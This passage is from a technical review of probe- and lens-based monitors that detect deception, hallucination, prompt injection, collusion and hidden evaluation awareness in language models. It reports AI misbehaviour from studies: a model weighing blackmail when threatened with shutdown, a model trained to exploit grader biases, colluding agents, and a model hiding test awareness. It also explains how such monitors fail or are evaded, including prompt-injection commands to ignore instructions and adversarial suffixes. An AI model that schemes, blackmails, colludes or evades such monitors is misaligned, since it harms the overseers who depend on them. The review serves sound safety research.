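CCA keeps the directions that are most correlated between layers, whether or not they help separate lies from honest answers. A conversation's topic, language and format probably persist through many layers. Suppose 40 such directions have a correlation of 0.99 between layers, and the direction for lying has a correlation of 0.90. A 32-dimensional subspace would leave out the lying direction, even if a probe on either layer could detect it easily. A subspace with over 1,000 dimensions might keep it, but the classifier would then have over 1,000 weights to fit.

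The variance-based subspaces in the LayerMix study can lose a signal because it is small. CCA can keep a small signal if the layers share it, but discards what they don't share. Most practical versions of CCA start by removing low-variance directions, so they can lose a signal in both ways. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may overlook information that has low variance or is specific to a few layers.

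Second, combining layers helps least along directions where the layers agree closely. By the earlier formula for averages, a score with a correlation of 0.99 between layers keeps 99.2% of its variance when averaged over five layers, so the average is practically the same as the score from one layer. A shared subspace also excludes any signal that one layer adds and a later one removes, and such signals may be part of what Anthropic's probe gains from using every layer.

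A shared subspace could still be useful when labels are scarce. One could learn it from many thousands of unlabelled conversations, then fit a few dozen weights on a hundred labelled examples. Lee and colleagues saw a similar benefit from reducing a single layer to a few directions, although they used the labels to find those directions. A fair test would compare the shared subspace with the same number of high-variance directions from a single layer. Otherwise, any gain could come from having fewer weights to fit.

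The choice of activations to compare also matters, because CCA can keep the signal a monitor needs if that signal is one of the few things the two sets have in common. In one of the logic datasets, for example, both versions of each text end with the same sentence saying whether the conclusion is true, so the shared subspace could include the answer. One could similarly pair conversations on different topics that are either both honest or both deceptive, so that topic would no longer correlate between the two sides, but this requires labeling each conversation as honest or deceptive.

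When the second set of variables is just the label, 0 or 1, CCA gives an ordinary linear probe with weights proportional to the Σ⁻¹δ from the mean-shift analysis.

### Does layer similarity predict the gain from an ensemble?

Averaging unpenalised linear probes from two layers gains nothing if the layers differ only by an invertible linear change, such as the rotation discussed earlier. Ideally, a similarity measure would also show which layers are worth combining in less extreme cases. None of the studies here measures both the similarity of the layers and the gain from an ensemble, but we can draw some conclusions from the definitions of similarity measures.

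CCA gives an upper limit on r, the within-class correlation between the probes' scores that determines the gain. The largest canonical correlation is the highest correlation possible between linear scores from two layers, so if it were 0.5 on honest texts, r for linear probes on those layers could not exceed 0.5 on those texts. This limit is rarely useful in the residual stream, because neighbouring layers almost certainly share at least one direction with a correlation close to 1.

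The average canonical correlation and CKA are even less informative about a particular probe. In the earlier example with topic and lying, CKA was 0.999 although the lying scores were unrelated. If probes on the two layers used only those scores and were equally good, their errors could be independent, and averaging their outputs would then increase the separation between the classes by about 41%. Low similarity doesn't guarantee a gain, since one layer may have no useful signal.

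Kornblith and colleagues report one result that links similarity to probe accuracy in a very deep image network. CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of logistic regressions trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Here, high similarity went together with equal accuracy. But two equally accurate probes can still make different mistakes, and the experiment didn't test whether averaging the probes would help.

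To measure the correlation between the probes' scores directly, one trains a probe on each layer, scores held-out honest texts, and computes r for each pair of layers, then does the same for deceptive texts. If the activations are already stored, this takes little more work than computing CKA. Unlike CCA and CKA, the correlation also depends on the direction each probe uses.

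## Reading each layer through the model's own vocabulary

A shared subspace gives several layers common coordinates, but finding which coordinates indicate lying still requires labelled examples. A vocabulary readout uses the tokens in the model's vocabulary as coordinates, and these already have known meanings. A detector can use the whole sequence of readouts, from early layers to late ones.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

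The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the simplest readout, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix U to the activation h(l) after layer l. If Δ(l+1), …, Δ(L) are the contributions of the remaining layers, the model's actual output scores are

U·norm(h(l) + Δ(l+1) + … + Δ(L))

The logit lens sets all the Δ terms to zero.

The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for some later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give two reasons. First, the later layers may add something that is far from zero on average. If they always raise the score of "the" by 3, for example, the logit lens underestimates the odds of "the" by a factor of e³, or about 20, at every earlier layer. Second, the directions a model uses drift between layers, so the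 output matrix misinterprets early activations. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the readouts made no sense before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A(l) and vector b(l) for each layer:

p(l) = softmax(U·norm(A(l)·h(l) + b(l)))

Training makes p(l) as close as possible to the model's final prediction, so it needs only unlabeled text. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with little or no loss in performance. An operator may therefore not need to train new lenses after every round of fine-tuning.

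### Middle layers that answer correctly

The readouts from successive layers form a prediction trajectory. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this trajectory to show where a model goes wrong. The researchers gave models 14 text classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one condition, the example labels were all consistently wrong, as if every positive review were marked negative and vice versa.

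With the logit lens, accuracy was about the same for correct and wrong examples up to a "critical layer", then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. These are its average accuracies:

| GPT-J | Correct examples | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Readout after layer 16 | 64.0% | 47.7% |
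| Full model without late attention | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Full model without late feed-forward blocks | 65.8% | 38.0% |

Removing attention from the late layers helps about as much as skipping those layers entirely, which suggests that late attention copies the wrong labels from the examples. The same comparison gave gains of only 2.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 0.9 points for GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5.

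A monitor could look for answers that later layers overturn, but these changes are often improvements, since accuracy tends to rise with depth when the examples are correct. The accuracies also depend on a correction that compares each label's probability with its typical value over the whole dataset, which a monitor would have to estimate from earlier traffic.

### A detector built on the trajectory

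Belrose and colleagues used trajectories to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker inserts into a model's input. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added command to ignore its instructions and print a given wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer. With four answers and 36 layers, this gives 144 numbers per question. They trained two standard outlier detectors on these numbers, using only normal prompts.

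The tuned lens with the better outlier detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on five of the nine tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. Its mean was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the logit lens with the same detector. But a baseline that measured how unusual the activation was at a single middle layer had a mean of 0.89. It beat the tuned lens on two tasks and lost clearly on only one. So the test is good evidence for the tuned lens over the logit lens, but it doesn't show that a trajectory over all the layers is better than one full activation. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two.

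The attack was also easy to detect because every injected prompt contained nearly the same sentence, which a text search would have found. An outlier detector flags anything unusual, so it could also flag a harmless request in an unfamiliar format.

Later detectors reduce each readout to its entropy, H = −Σ p·log p, which is low when the readout concentrates on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) records the entropy of three logit-lens readouts at each layer, taken from the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. A model with 32 layers gives 96 numbers, which are used to detect hallucinations. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks entropy from token to token at selected middle layers to detect jailbreaks. Entropy is convenient because nobody has to choose which words to look for, but it discards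 the words themselves. A readout with 90% of its probability on a wrong answer can have the same entropy as one with 90% on the right answer, so a detector that uses only entropy could miss a confident error.

### ICR Probe: how each layer changes the stream

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, also reduce each layer to one number, but they use the layer's update to the residual stream instead of a vocabulary readout. For each token, they compute two distributions over the tokens in its context:

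1. Project the layer's update onto the activation of every token, and apply softmax to the results. This gives P, which shows whose activations the update resembles.
2. Average the layer's attention weights over its attention heads. This gives Q, which shows which tokens the layer attended to.

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them,

ICR = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P·log(P/M)

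The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block added knowledge stored in the model's weights. This interpretation is questionable because attention transforms the vectors it copies, so an update that comes entirely from attention can still point away from the activations of the tokens it attended to.

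The ICR Probe averages the scores over tokens and feeds the resulting L numbers to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters, trained on labelled hallucinations. The researchers compared it with SAPLMA, a network with about 110,000 parameters that reads one layer's activation, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The ICR Probe had the best AUROC in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, with a mean of 0.788 against 0.763 for SAPLMA. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the ICR Probe's performance fell by 8.6% on average and SAPLMA's by 10.2%.

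Using all the layers seems to help here. In Gemma 2, the mean AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.797 without the early third of the layers, to 0.749 without the middle third and to 0.770 without the last third. But this only shows that no third is redundant when each layer is reduced to this one-number summary. The probe may need many layers to make up for how little the summary keeps of each one, whereas a linear probe on a single layer can use all 4,000 numbers of the activation. A well-regularised linear probe on the best layer would have been a more useful baseline.

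### What a model holds in working memory

The tuned lens has a drawback for monitoring. Because it learns to predict the final output, it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss unspoken intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore replace the learned matrix with a measured one. They compute how a small change to the activation at layer l and token t would change the final activation at t and every later token t′, and average over positions and a thousand prompts:

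J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(l, t)

The Jacobian lens is then softmax(U·norm(J(l)·h(l))). If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The top tokens are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing the calculation down. The model wrote only the sentence, but the readouts in the middle of the word "crookedly" contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Gurnee and colleagues compare this store of concepts to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

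The researchers split the vector for a concept into a readable part, made of a few word directions, and a remainder. The readable part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Readouts from the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few layers showed the next token, so only layers in between are useful.

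The team also applied the lens to safety tests. In one scenario, the model receives information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for 28 words about artificial situations reduced the share of responses that explicitly called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the directions affect what the model does.

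In another test, a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade it had "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even on neutral questions. An otherwise similar model without this goal never did, and the logit lens showed neither word. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, though. Someone who didn't would have to notice those two words among many ordinary ones.

### Testing the readouts as monitors

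A harder test comes from Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it treats a prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign gives a label for each prompt. They then tried to predict it with methods built on the original model, for which the sign had no such meaning. These are the AUROCs just before the reasoning starts:

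| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 |

Neither method is reliable, and both figures are optimistic because they come from the best of 22 lens readouts and the best of ten probes, both chosen on the test data. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632. The BBH results may reflect something else, since the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

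The label can also be wrong. The model used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. If it recognised some of the other 95% as tests, a correct readout on those prompts would count as a false alarm.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, had more success with groups of four agents, two of which sometimes had secret instructions to collude. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readouts just before replying. But 33 of the same agents also had one when their instructions were honest, which is far too many false positives for an alarm. Words for remorse alone appeared in the readouts of 51 colluding agents and only 3 honest ones.

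Their detector, J-PACT, uses no word list or labels. It breaks each agent's activation down into word directions and computes zᵢ, the share of agent i's total weight that falls on a given word. It measures how strongly agents i and j share the word as g = √(zᵢ·zⱼ), then subtracts the average sharing between either of them and the agents outside the pair. If "hide" has a 10% share in two of four agents and none in the other two, the contrast for the first pair is 0.10, but it would be zero if the word had a 10% share in all four. J-PACT averages each pair's contrasts over layers, turns and the words the pair shares, and uses the highest pair average as the score for the whole conversation.

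| Scenarios | J-PACT | Word list | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.745 | 0.993 |
| Hidden signals in a card game | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.652 | 0.729 |

J-PACT fails on the transfer scenarios, where agents have different roles and the detector observes each of them only once. Two honest reviewers share concepts that a developer doesn't, so they look like conspirators. Without labels, a detector has to rely on an assumption about honest behaviour, and here a shift in the data made that assumption false. The supervised probe also did much worse on these scenarios, but it stayed well above chance.

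### A probe with ready-made weights

If U_c is the row of the output matrix for word c, the word's score at layer l, leaving out the normalisation, is

U_c·J(l)·h(l) = w·h(l), where w = J(l)ᵀU_c

This method is a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of labelled examples. The weights for a word correspond to that same word at every layer, so one can average the word's scores over a band of layers without any training. The self-report baseline in the FIBS study is a simpler case that uses only the last layer and two possible answers.

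The disadvantage is that the lens uses the word's direction as w without fitting it to the task, so it lacks the noise cancelling that helped the trained probes in the LayerMix study. The results also depend heavily on which words someone chooses. In Donnelly and colleagues' test, another word list, taken from Anthropic, had a median AUROC of only 0.531. Setting an alarm threshold still requires some harmless examples.

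Some of the model's states don't correspond to a single word. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate tokens, and a plan may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues also found that well-practised computations can bypass the readable part of the activation. For example, the model can use the length of a line to decide where to break it without that length appearing in the readouts. They warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic in the same way.

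This makes the absence of a word hard to interpret. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to go along with facts stated in their prompts. The researchers counted words related to falsity in the Jacobian lens to check whether the models internally rejected those facts, and found no sign of rejection. But a model that had learned to go along with the facts automatically could give the same result.

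## Model size: scaling laws for one-layer and all-layer probes

Unlike a vocabulary readout, a trained probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so anyone planning a monitor for a new model has to decide how many labels to collect and whether to use one layer or all of them. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for rules for making both decisions in advance. They trained probes for 2,400 combinations of model, task, probe design and number of labels, three times each.

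### Six datasets and two probes

Most public safety datasets are too easy for this purpose. On the 14 that Wu and Wei could check, a classifier that used only the words had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. They therefore built six harder datasets out of minimal pairs, in which two closely matched texts have opposite labels:

| Dataset | Same in both examples | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A person or thing and a sentence template | The answer, such as "United States Army" or "United States Marine Corps" |
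| Sycophancy | The assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | The content to judge | The policy clause |
| General harm | Much of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | The jailbreak template around a request | The request |
| Prompt injection | The email, web page or document that contains a request | The request |

The 20 models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from five families. All are base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. The number of training labels ranges from 32 to a million.

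The one-layer probe is a penalised logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, at one of several candidate depths. The all-layer probe has the same design as Anthropic's jailbreak classifier and scores every token. For Qwen2.5 7B, the one-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### The two laws

Wu and Wei measure probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels on the truth task, the all-layer probe's error falls from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the errors follow

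E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Doubling the model's size multiplies the error (1 − AUROC) by 0.86. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.91, similar to the 5% gain per tenfold increase that Nordby and colleagues reported for deception probes. The next tenfold increase adds less because the AUROC is already closer to 1.

E(N) is the floor that the error approaches as labels accumulate. With D labels, the error is

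E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N), where B = 3,400

The last factor is the fraction of the gap between guessing and the floor that the probe has yet to close. It equals one half when D√N = B, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close half the gap.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,650 and the remaining share is 3,400/6,050 = 0.56. The error is then 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 ≈ 0.32. With 100,000 labels, the remaining share is 0.013 and the error is about 0.10.

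The law is somewhat optimistic for the real Qwen2.5 7B. It predicts an error of 0.17 with 6,200 labels, but the measured error was 0.20, and even a million labels did not bring it down to 0.10. Over all seven Qwen2.5 models, the typical deviation is 0.03 and the largest is 0.115. The measurements for individual models show how uneven the trend is:

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Weights in the all-layer probe | Labels to get halfway to the floor | Labels for an error of 0.15 |
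|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 21,504 | 8,200 | Not reached |
| 1.5B | 28 | 43,008 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 3B | 36 | 73,728 | 980 | 8,500 |
| 7B | 28 | 100,352 | 2,100 | 16,000 |
| 14B | 48 | 245,760 | 850 | 3,700 |
| 32B | 64 | 327,680 | 1,400 | 6,800 |
| 72B | 80 | 655,360 | 240 | 790 |

The probe for the largest model has 30 times as many weights as the probe for the smallest, but needs about a thirtieth as many labels to get halfway. The number of weights is therefore a poor predictor of how many labels a probe needs.

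The all-layer probe improves with model size even when the number of layers stays the same. Larger models usually have more layers to combine, which could explain the improvement, so Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that have the same number of layers but different sizes. Over the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error was on average 30% lower in the larger model of each pair, as the size law predicts. The one-layer probe's error was about 40% lower.

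Some of the improvement on the truth task probably comes from models knowing more facts. A model that has never learned where Bruce Darnell served cannot represent whether a statement about his service is true. Consistent with this, the one-layer probe's error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the released model, although the model's size did not change.

The sycophancy dataset was meant to control for knowledge by keeping only facts that the 0.5B chat model judged correctly. A pair of statements passed if the model answered "yes" to the true one and "no" to the false one. Only 71,708 of about 576,000 pairs (12%) passed, whereas random answers would pass 25% of the time, so many of the facts it kept could be lucky guesses.

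### Some families improve much faster than others

The same two formulas fit the other families, with different constants. These are the results on the truth task:

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplier per doubling, all layers | Error multiplier per doubling, one layer | Labels to get halfway at 8 billion parameters, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 140 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 440 |
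| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 510 |

A fourfold increase in model size would cut the all-layer probe's error by 42% in Qwen3.5 but by only 14% in Ministral-3. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because their sizes span a factor of only about four. When Wu and Wei fitted the scaling law to two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, the slope varied so much that error rose with size for one pair. The slope became stable once they used about four sizes covering a tenfold range.

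Within a model family, the scaling laws are useful for planning. When fitted on the smaller models, they predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two models. They also fit the share of positive cases missed at a 1% or 0.1% false-positive rate about as well as the AUROC-based error.

The base-model law has to be refit for deployed chat models, because it always overestimated the one-layer probe's error on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, by 0.084 on average. Wu and Wei did not test the all-layer probe on chat models.

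### Where the all-layer probe overtakes

With few labels, the one-layer probe is better than the all-layer probe at every model size. At 32 labels on Qwen2.5 72B, its AUROC is 0.28 higher. On the truth task, the all-layer probe first leads at 10,000 labels for the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 for the four smaller ones. For the 32B model, the measured curves cross at 9,100 labels, and the scaling laws fitted on smaller models predicted 9,300.

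This could explain why concatenation did poorly in the LayerMix study but worked for Anthropic, which had far more data. However, the crossover point depends on the task and the model. Over random draws from all six tasks, choosing by the fitted laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels.

The benefit of the all-layer probe also shrinks as models grow. With a million labels, its AUROC is 0.08 higher than the one-layer probe's on the 0.5B model, but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. In every model family in the table except Ministral-3, the one-layer probe's error falls faster with size than the all-layer probe's. A difference of 0.005 can still matter at a very strict threshold, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that skipping layers let more attacks through.

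The choice of layer matters less in large models. The best single layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, using that layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model and 0.018 on the 72B model.

### The extra tokens may matter more than the extra layers

The two probes use different tokens as well as different layers, so the crossover does not measure the value of combining layers. Another experiment suggests that the difference in tokens could explain much of the crossover. Wu and Wei used one layer but learned a weight for each of the last 64 token positions. This did worse than using the last token alone with 100 labels, but with 10,000 labels it lowered the error by 0.046 on the 1.5B model and 0.040 on the 7B model. The all-layer probe had not yet caught up with the last-token probe at 10,000 labels.

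On the 32B model, the learned weights still led by 0.008 with a million labels, slightly more than the all-layer probe's lead. The experiment used a smaller test set, so the comparison is rough, but using more tokens from one layer seems to work at least as well here as using all the layers. The study did not test an all-layer probe on the last token alone, which would settle the question.

### How new are the test examples?

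The truth and sycophancy tests use relations that do not appear in training. For example, a probe might be trained on statements about birthplaces and employers, then tested on statements about marriages. This is a mild distribution shift, because the test sentences are still short facts from the same database in the same style. In two of the test relations, spelling partly reveals the answer.

The other four tasks hold out only individual pairs or pieces of content. Their test examples come from the same sources as the training examples and use the same kinds of jailbreak template and document. No probe is trained on one task and tested on another. The datasets also supply all the text, so the models never produce the lies or harmful answers. The laws therefore predict how a probe will do on a new model only when the data is similar to the probe's training data.

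### Do models of different sizes represent things alike?

If large and small models represented a concept in the same way, a probe might not need new labels for each model. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B using sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own, then used SVCCA to measure how similar the paired features' weights were.

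The similarity peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. It was about 0.35 in the early layers and at most 0.034 for randomly paired features. But representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between features, never gave a score above 0.22, so the amount of agreement depends heavily on the measure. Both models come from the same developer, which makes agreement more likely.

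In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in 23 models from four families. In each model, they selected 42 to 101 neurons, from any layer, that predicted sycophancy, and reduced their activity to a small subspace. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the subspaces of each pair of models on the same examples. The leading canonical correlation averaged 0.94, against 0.37 for randomly chosen neurons. Averaged over all directions, the correlation was 0.63 within families and 0.48 between them.

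The high leading correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose neurons that predict the label and both models process the same labelled examples. Two subspaces that each separate sycophantic from truthful answers will correlate strongly even if they share nothing else. The correlation within each class would be more informative, for the same reason as with averaged probes.

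The same study tracked Llama 3.1 8B through further training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, rotated the subspaces for sycophancy and repetition by an average of 25°. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, rotated them by only 8°. An operator might therefore be able to keep using the same subspace after preference training, but should probably check it after supervised fine-tuning.

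A probe can still work after the signal's direction turns. If the noise is equal in all directions, turning the signal by an angle θ multiplies the separation between the classes by cos θ. A separation of 3 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.983, which falls to 0.967 after a turn of 30° and 0.856 after 60°. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests the simplest form of reuse by applying a base model's probe unchanged to the same layer of a successor and comparing it with a probe trained on the successor.

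### Moving a probe through a linear map

Unrelated models need a translation step, because their activations may differ in length and use different directions. Suppose a researcher runs models A and B on the same unlabelled texts and fits a linear map that predicts A's activations from B's:

h_A ≈ M·h_B + c

Substituting this into a probe trained on A gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

The result is an ordinary linear probe for B with weights Mᵀw, so it takes no more computation than a new one.

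*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) transferred probes between two tiny Pythia models, from one with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. On average over eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

Moving probes also works fairly well between model families. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The moved probes kept 81 to 91% of the AUROC above 0.5. For example, if a model's own probe scored 0.90, keeping 85% would mean a score of 0.84.

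The most detailed test comes from Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. They used a single layer 60% of the way through each model and fitted the map on 600 neutral sentences, allowing only rotations and reflections. These are the AUROCs for 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, where the mean-shift probe is simply the difference between the class means:

| Task | Mean-shift probe trained on the target | Mean-shift probe, moved | Logistic probe, moved |
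|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts and harmless lookalikes | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500, maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| Sycophancy, whether the model gives in to the user | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Sycophancy is the hardest case because the label depends on what each model does. The models often differ in when they are sycophantic, so a probe that correctly predicts one model's behaviour can be wrong about another's. A probe for deception would have the same problem whenever two models lie in different situations.

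Within one model, LayerMix's logistic probes did much better than a projection onto the mean shift because they could cancel noise. Noise cancelling can become a weakness when a probe is moved to another model, because it relies on low-variance directions. Alpman and Altun found that these correspond less well between models than high-variance directions do.

A more accurate map doesn't help either. With 20,000 sentences, flexible maps explained 58 to 66% of the variance in the activations, compared with 41% for a scaled rotation, but probes moved with the flexible maps did worse on all four main tasks. Preserving directions that barely vary in neutral text does little to improve a map's fit to that text. One of the flexible maps shrank such directions seven times as much as the dominant ones. A safety signal can easily lie in these directions, since the mean shift for made-up answers accounted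 for less than 3% of the variance.

Using every layer did not improve transfer in this study. Alpman and Altun compared their method with Bakker and Louizos's all-layer method, which represents a text by its distances to a set of reference texts at each layer. With logistic probes, the all-layer method had a median AUROC of 0.712 over the four main tasks, and the rotated one-layer probes scored 0.108 higher. The two methods also represent the text differently, so the extra layers may not explain the all-layer method's lower score.

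Combining several layers did help against an attacker. When the attacker had 20 attempts to find a suffix that lowered the score, a single probe moved from another model detected 50% of prompt injections at a 1% false-positive rate. An ensemble over four layers detected 64%, and a probe trained on the target model detected 83%.

Alpman and Altun set the alarm threshold for 5% false alarms on unrelated harmless prompts, but the moved probe then flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts. A probe trained on the target model flagged 27%, so most of the extra false alarms came from the prompts used to set the threshold. When they set the threshold on harmless XSTest prompts instead, the moved probe caught 81% of unsafe ones at a 5% false-positive rate, close to the 86% caught by the target's own probe.

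Moving a probe saves few labels. On the four main tasks, a moved probe did about as well as one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model. An operator who still has the original labelled texts can run them through the new model and train a new probe, which also benefits from any increase in model size. Under the scaling law for Qwen2.5, an all-layer probe trained on 10,000 truth labels has an error of 0.14 on a 7B model and 0.08 on a 72B model. A moved probe is therefore mainly useful when the original texts are private or no longer available.

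## New data: where probes fail and whether more layers help

Wu and Wei's scaling laws apply when the test data resemble the training data. Once deployed, a monitor will have to handle writing styles, tasks and kinds of lies that are missing from its training set. A probe that looks almost perfect on familiar data may do no better than guessing on new data. Whether extra layers help depends on why the probe fails.

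### Changes of style in Gemma 3

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar tested deception probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset pairs factual questions with a system prompt that tells the model either to answer honestly or to give a false answer. Kumar trained a logistic regression on the last token of the response at every layer and kept the best layer. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size.

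Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm, and retrained some of them with four of the styles added to the training data. These are the mean AUROCs:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral text and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
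| Neutral text and four styles | Four new styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the largest model, the probe detected lying perfectly in neutral text but was useless when the style changed. Training it on more varied data fixed this without adding layers. The activations must therefore have held a usable signal in the unfamiliar styles too, and the first probe had apparently learned something that correlated with lying only in neutral text.

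The recovery may be narrower than it looks. The four new styles still use the same kind of question and the same two instructions, so a probe that detects the instruction to lie would do just as well. This is plausible because in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite being told to lie, and a probe with an AUROC near 1 must give those answers high scores too.

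Kumar also tested whether probes transfer between different kinds of deception, using role-playing scenarios and the MASK benchmark. The best layer varied from 8 of 26 in the smallest model to 33 of 34 in the next, so using the wrong layer could have explained the failures to transfer. To check, Kumar retrained the probe on the original data at the layer that worked best for the new data. This slightly lowered the AUROC on the new data, by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model, and left large gaps of 0.336 and 0.425. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception differ in direction and that the choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. The test covered two models and moved the probe from one layer to another, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from combining layers.

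Kumar also argues, less convincingly, that deception does not have a single direction. Kumar's evidence is that a probe on the leading principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five components gave more than 0.90. But every linear probe uses a single direction w, including the ones that scored 0.998, and that direction doesn't have to be the one with the most variance. The failed transfers are better evidence that no one direction works for all kinds of deception.

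### From role-playing to sandbagging

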